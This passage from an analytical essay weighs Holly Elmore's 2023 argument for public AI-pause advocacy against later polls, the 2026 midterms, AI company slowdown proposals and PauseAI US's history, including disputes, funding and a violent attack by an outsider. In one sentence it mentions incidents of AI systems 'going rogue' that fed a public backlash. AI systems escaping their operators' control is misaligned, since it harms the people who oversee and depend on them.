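Elmore called the public "shockingly supportive" of a pause. In an August 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately. An earlier YouGov poll, taken just after the Future of Life Institute's letter, found 58 to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on how the question was phrased. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. Support held up under several wordings, so it is unlikely to be the product of one slanted question.

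A well-known result from animal advocacy suggests caution in reading polls. In a 2017 Sentience Institute poll, about 47% of American adults backed a ban on slaughterhouses, even though nearly all Americans eat meat. When Rethink Priorities tested the idea again, it found only about 15% support. Many people will agree to an appealing proposal before thinking about what they would have to give up. Even a considered opinion may lack salience, meaning it has little effect on how people vote. Harrison mentioned a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. But no more than that named Medicare or Social Security, which are politically risky to change, so a low ranking does not prove that voters are indifferent.

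Americans still tell pollsters they are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

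A rise in concern that campaigners could take credit for is harder to find. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll is close to the 76% that Elmore quoted three years earlier, though the questions differed. Pew Research Center (2026), which repeats its questions, found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later. Greater familiarity with AI has also not made people comfortable with its pace, which Elmore feared would happen once society became "entangled" with it.

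The polls show clearer support for slowing AI development than for her indefinite halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. A worldwide pause would also need the agreement of countries where people feel differently about AI. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

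### Whether extinction is a good message

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none.

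Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which is good news for the broad coalition Elmore wanted. But whichever headlines they read, participants thought these immediate harms were much more likely than catastrophe. The experiments also could not show whether reading a few headlines changes how anyone votes.

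In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings about extinction had failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a pause campaign may recruit more supporters by talking about job losses than about superintelligence, but those supporters might settle for help with jobs instead of a pause.

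Hearing the argument at length can change minds, at least among people willing to attend a talk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the public, so a similar talk might move a random group of voters less.

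### The 2026 midterm elections

Elmore predicted that politicians would notice public concern and come to see restrictions on AI as a safer choice. The industry could use the 2026 congressional elections to make supporting restrictions look risky. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

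Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October, Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million and received no donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The fund had spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

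Groups favouring AI safety also raised and spent money. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic supports, gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety. These figures come from separate announcements and are not totals, so they do not show which side spent more.

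Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and Irwin write for, concluded afterwards that the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well. It said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature. But AI seemed to have decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures. Politicians had good reason to think regulation was popular, but less reason to fear that opposing it would lose them their seats.

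Elmore's prediction about politicians therefore looks broadly right, but it is much less clear that campaigners caused this. Hashim and Irwin blamed Leading the Future's troubles on its own mistakes and on a backlash after several incidents in which AI systems went rogue. Some of the money on the safety side came from inside the industry, from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also noted that data centres had become prominent in major races. Voters who object to data centres may never have heard of a campaign to pause AI.

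### The party split

Elmore's nightmare was that Trump would take up the phrase "Pause AI" and push his opponents to support faster AI development. Almost the reverse has happened. Ortutay and Sanders reported that Trump has resisted slowing down for fear of giving China an advantage. His opponents have become more worried about AI.

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a September poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

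The parties are closer on the pace of AI development. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. An earlier YouGov (2026) poll, from around the start of June, found a smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so, though the change of pollster could explain some of the difference. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

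AI became a more partisan issue, as Elmore expected, but majorities in both parties still want AI development to go more slowly. Trump's own position is at least as plausible a cause of the split as campaigning, so her opponents cannot easily blame campaigners for it. But Elmore cannot prove that the split would have happened without them.

### What the companies did

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

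In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training runs. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei has moved towards Elmore's position, but he still opposes a general pause.

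On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. That would put the burden of proof on the companies, as Elmore wanted, but it is still only a proposal.

Elmore predicted that companies might adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image and please regulators. Public opinion may well have influenced them, but so may rapid progress in AI and pressure from their own staff. The employees' letter is some evidence against her forecast that people would never gain much of the influence they hoped for by working with the companies. Insiders did push for a slowdown, though they asked the government for help instead of relying on their employers.

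Elmore's most specific prediction about the companies was that, under enough outside pressure, they might beg ARC to evaluate their models. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

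The companies did not beg, but they gave outside evaluators much more access than they had in 2023. Anthropic made its announcement about two weeks after Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. The timing is weak evidence that public opinion played a part, since such arrangements take time to negotiate and METR's staff had spent years building relationships with the companies. Anthropic compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, so Elmore's worry about testers who have to keep the companies happy still applies.

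## What happened when Elmore put the plan into practice

PauseAI US, the organisation Elmore founded and runs, is the closest thing to a test of her essay's plan. It cannot settle whether public advocacy works, because it is a single case and its results depend on one leader's choices as well as on the plan. But it offers evidence on three claims she made in 2023: that advocacy is cheap, that it brings in new people, and that the risk of one campaigner's conduct reflecting badly on everyone was shrinking.

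### From protests to an organisation

Elmore had been campaigning for five months when her essay appeared. The day before, in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), she had invited people to demonstrate outside Meta's office. Meta was letting anyone download the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Elmore objected that users could then remove any safety measures. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, also gives the opposing view that only an open approach can make the technology trustworthy. PauseAI Global's list of past protests marks the Meta protest as "not officially PauseAI".

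PauseAI Global and its allies held the next protest, an official one, in seven places in six countries on 21 October, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. By the time of her interview with The Inside View, Elmore was running the American side of the movement. She registered PauseAI US in California as a nonprofit public benefit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI Global's records. PauseAI Global's own legal body, a Dutch foundation, dates from 13 February, so the American group was never a branch of an older legal entity. Before the two groups fell out, PauseAI Global described itself as the international coordinator of several national organisations, including PauseAI US, that ran their own campaigns.

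The essay defended work that was already under way. Elmore credits the Future of Life Institute's letter with prompting that work, and she took the word "pause" from the letter. The essay may have won her donors and volunteers, but she would probably have founded the organisation without it.

### What the money bought

About 30 to 40 people came to the San Francisco protest in October 2023. One of them, commenting under *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*, guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed the protest in two hours. They already knew roughly 80% of the protesters from the Bay Area's EA, rationalist and AI alignment circles, and thought the campaign had not yet started an independent movement.

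Elmore estimated that each protest cost around $2,000, excluding her salary. The attendee objected that the protesters bore most of the cost, and that the total was above $10,000 if many of them had time worth $100 an hour or more. Both figures are small for a political campaign. Others doubted that the protesters would have spent their Saturday earning money, and one said they would happily have paid to be there.

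Staff cost much more than protests. In November 2024 Elmore budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and at most $15,000 for events. For 2026 she projected total spending of $440,000, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million to hire more people and build a reserve. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British group's costs at about £100,000 a year.

The work has also moved away from protest. Elmore told Shapira in a 2026 interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had expected to spend much of her time protesting against the industry. Her organisation now concentrates on helping constituents talk to their elected representatives, and she has moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to that work.

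Her organising director, Felix De Simone, came from environmental campaigns and started lobbying in Washington in August 2024. By that November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, and he reported that many had never heard of the danger of losing control of AI. PauseAI US has since counted 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. Three employees and their volunteers can therefore do a lot of lobbying, but these counts don't measure whether it changed anyone's vote.

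In April 2026 the organisation held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where volunteers learned to lobby and then lobbied Congress. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. They asked offices to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development, to speak publicly about extinction risk, and to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill was stuck in committee at the time. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), by a participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reports that staffers asked good questions and that the meetings produced some promising leads. The writer admitted that such meetings are hard to judge because staffers are paid to be friendly.

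It is hard to credit PauseAI US with any change in the law. In 2024 it ran workshops where volunteers wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 PauseAI US (2025) asked supporters to contact their senators about a budget bill measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the measure that July by 99 votes to 1, but state attorneys general and many other groups had also opposed it. A single small group is unlikely to have decided a vote with such a wide margin.

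The evidence on recruitment is a little better. Volunteers came to PauseCon from places as far from the AI industry as Boise, Idaho, and Anchorage, Alaska. The organisation had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year. One organiser described people at a stall signing a petition as soon as they learned it was against AI. Elmore has said that her supporters include artists worried about copyright, actors protecting their likenesses and climate activists, the sort of coalition she hoped for in 2023.

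Protest crowds are still small. In March 2026, Elmore spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most were men and nearly all were white. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, which is fast growth from a low base. Advocacy has reached people whom technical research would not have, but it is still far from a mass movement.

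### The OpenAI protest

Elmore's essay assumed that a simple message would survive repetition, but one of her own protests went wrong before anyone outside the campaign had repeated its message. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and a group called No AGI protested at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Their general demand was a pause, and their specific demand was that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon.

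OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services, but the publicity at first said it had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore explained that she had confused the two terms while writing the press release and her proofreaders had missed it. She said she spent hours tracking down copies, added notes acknowledging the error and told the protesters' group chat. She also planned to have her first employee check all future communications.

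Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the correction missed the main problem. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) pointed out that the work OpenAI had announced was on open-source cybersecurity tools, and that the company was also discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. The publicity mentioned none of this, so readers would imagine more warlike work. Samin had warned Elmore about the wording in late January. He wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the military message, and that his housemate lost interest in going after learning the details.

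Elmore denied that she had meant to deceive people. She told a commenter who had set her motives aside that she had been too immersed in the subject to realise readers would assume the work involved combat or weapons. The commenter thought that somebody who received the flyer and later learned the facts would be unlikely to listen to the organisation again. That is a serious problem for a campaign that asks people to trust it about a danger they cannot see.

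Her explanation of the first error is believable, and she corrected it openly. But the corrected text still left out what readers most needed to know, even though Samin had raised the problem about two weeks earlier. Elmore had argued in 2023 that an organiser could manage without technical expertise, and the campaign didn't need any here. It needed someone who would read its publicity as a stranger would and had the authority to change it.

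### The break with effective altruism

Elmore wrote her essay for effective altruists, but by late 2025 she no longer considered herself one of them. She wrote on the EA Forum that she had given up trying to persuade its members, and that PauseAI was not an EA organisation. In her shortform posts she wrote that the movement had "a serious courage problem" because its members feared opposing AI companies or losing the legitimacy that came with access to them.

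Some readers agreed. One who had worked at OpenAI wrote that the companies had made racing ahead seem cool and talking about extinction seem uncool, and that this affected even people who thought they were immune. Others objected that she was blaming a whole movement for the choices of a minority. A commenter under *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* cited a survey of EA Forum users. In it, 13% never wanted anyone to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if AI reached a particular threshold, and 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory.

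About 60% of those surveyed favoured some sort of halt. Elmore responded to this kind of evidence by saying that influence lay with people in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, who often worked with the companies, rather than with Forum users. Her complaint is more plausible about that smaller group, but she often addressed it to everyone. Several people who were undecided, or were already donating to PauseAI, said she was pushing them away.

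The dispute was partly about funding. Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She said she later concluded the organization was serving Anthropic's interests. This is her account of private conversations, and she offered no evidence of that motive. Elsewhere she complained that people had rejected her grant applications because they disliked protests, which is a simpler explanation.

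In November 2024 Elmore reported that PauseAI US had money only until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of AI safety grants, had earlier given it several smaller grants but gave it nothing in its main round. Some commenters suspected a conflict of interest, because the fund's backer, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in AI companies. Another replied that Tallinn generally did not vote on the fund's grants. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal for votes in an online donation contest, she added that many common charitable funders exclude political organisations, which would affect any group of this kind, regardless of its leader.

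PauseAI US survived, with help from one supporter who gave $90,000. A year later Elmore's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and she thought that having a variety of funders made the organisation more independent. The sums are still small for the field. Kairos, which develops people and organisations for AI safety work, has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, more than 50 times PauseAI US's projected annual spending. Elmore was right that campaigning is cheap, but it was still not easy to fund.

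### Stop AI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Elmore had ruled out violence and wanted protesters to obey the law. Two people involved in PauseAI, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted civil disobedience. Reichstadter had led PauseAI's team for mobilising supporters, and Kirchner had organised the OpenAI protest with Elmore. "I kicked them out," she told Fortune's Sharon Goldman. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the two men then founded Stop AI in 2024.

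The expulsion shows that Elmore could enforce a rule about methods, but it also led to a rival group with a similar name, Stop AI. One commenter on the EA Forum blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then retracted this after learning that Stop AI had done it. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says that it has always been nonviolent and that it removed both founders that year.

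On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors and threatened to burn the building. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. One read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting there when he was told that it would.

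Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare for the PauseCon demonstration. She told Goldman that the server was international and separate from her organisation's channels, and that she had no reason to think the man had much to do with PauseAI US. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, replied that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if the speaker never advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

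It is impossible to tell from thirty-four messages whether PauseAI encouraged this man, restrained him or made no difference. Organisers in both groups argue that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something better to do. Transformer cites the climate movement in support, which has described an existential danger for decades without provoking the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The reputational harm occurred regardless of who was right, and Elmore had to spend the week of her largest lobbying event answering questions about a crime.

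### The split with PauseAI Global

After the attack, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned violence and called personal attacks unethical. It did not name Elmore, but by then she was publicly criticising people who worked for or defended AI companies. Someone in the 2023 debate had worried that she would soon lose patience with considerate campaigning, and that worry now looked justified.

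On 26 March, the international group, PauseAI Global (2026), adopted rules that gave national chapters considerable autonomy but made them responsible for upholding its standards and protecting the movement's reputation. In late summer its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters to say that PauseAI Global officially disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. He supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which he considered contrary to the group's commitment to nonviolence. "We do not make humans the problem," he wrote. He also argued that shaming people would not build a broad movement.

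Elmore thinks personal criticism is necessary. In a post on X she wrote that it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and that "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique". According to a critic's summary of her wider defence, she argues that this is an emergency, that people find polite criticism easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that naming individuals brings in donations and volunteers.

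The announcement started a long argument on LessWrong. Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct still rejected the stated principle. One wrote that it is absurd to call judgements of people's character a kind of violence, because they are part of how a society decides whom to trust. Another suggested that a better rule would be to hold people to account for judgements that are wrong or badly argued.

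Perhaps the best defence of PauseAI Global's rule relied on a distinction between organisations and individuals. An organisation can check whether a company broke a promise, but it cannot know an employee's motives, and its members will tend to repeat whatever it says about those motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change its name, though he did not endorse all of its reasoning.

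Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US who interviews people about AI risk, thought Elmore sometimes judged people without giving enough of an argument. But he thought she made it easier for him and others to speak by going further than anyone else. When someone asked for evidence that harsh moral criticism shifts the Overton window, he offered only his own observation. The experiments on radical flanks don't settle that question either, because they tested protest tactics rather than personal criticism.

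Commenters also argued about an essay in which Elmore imagined Nuremberg-style trials for people responsible for an AI disaster. Critics thought the comparison suggested retroactive laws and executions. They also thought it would discourage safety researchers at AI companies from cooperating with campaigners. Defenders replied that a fair trial is society's alternative to violence. A call for trials is compatible with Elmore's rule against violence, but it gives people inside the companies less reason to help her.

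There is some direct evidence that Elmore's conduct lost the movement support. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed her approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group. A third said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked grants to all advocacy and to anything resembling a call for violence, very broadly defined, and that this had cost PauseAI Global funding. But an EA Forum reader thought her bluntness attracted people disillusioned with the movement. These people follow the field closely, so their views are weak evidence about voters, most of whom have probably never read Elmore's posts.

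Elmore's forecast about guilt by association has held up fairly well for people working inside institutions, but badly for other groups called PauseAI. Congressional offices still meet her volunteers, a MIRI employee lobbied alongside De Simone, and AI companies have given outside evaluators more access. But a commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told PauseAI Global that the public would not separate the two organisations' reputations, however clearly it explained the difference.

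The disendorsement could not remove Elmore, because PauseAI US is a separate legal entity. PauseAI Global said it still wanted to work with people in the United States, so American volunteers had to choose between two organisations with the same name and the same main demand. Some commenters wanted one of the organisations to change its name, and one commenter expected PauseAI US to run out of money.
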